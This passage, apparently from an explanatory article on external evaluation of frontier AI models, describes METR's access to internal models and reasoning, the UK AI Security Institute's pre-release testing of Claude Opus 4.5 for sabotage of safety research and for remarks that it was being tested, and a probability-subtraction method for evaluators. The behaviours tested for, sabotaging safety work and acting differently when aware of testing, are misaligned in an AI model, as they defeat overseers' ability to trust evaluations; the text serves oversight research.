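Outsiders can make these comparisons with open models, but models that developers have not yet released are the most likely to have new capabilities. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. That is enough to test a model and read its reasoning on a task, but subtracting predictions also requires token probabilities from two models, and a crosscoder requires their activations.

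Before Claude Opus 4.5 was released, Britain's AI Security Institute spent eight days testing an early version and compared its behavior with that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic. The institute found no sabotage of safety research by either model, and Opus 4.5 remarked about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested. As with any test, the results depended on which scenarios the testers chose.

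An evaluator could use subtraction without access to the weights. It could choose a large collection of text, keep it private until the new model was trained, and then ask the developer for one number per token from that model and one from a smaller or earlier model. The developer would learn which texts interested the evaluator, but the numbers would reveal little about how the model works, so the developer would have less reason to refuse than if the evaluator asked for activations or checkpoints.
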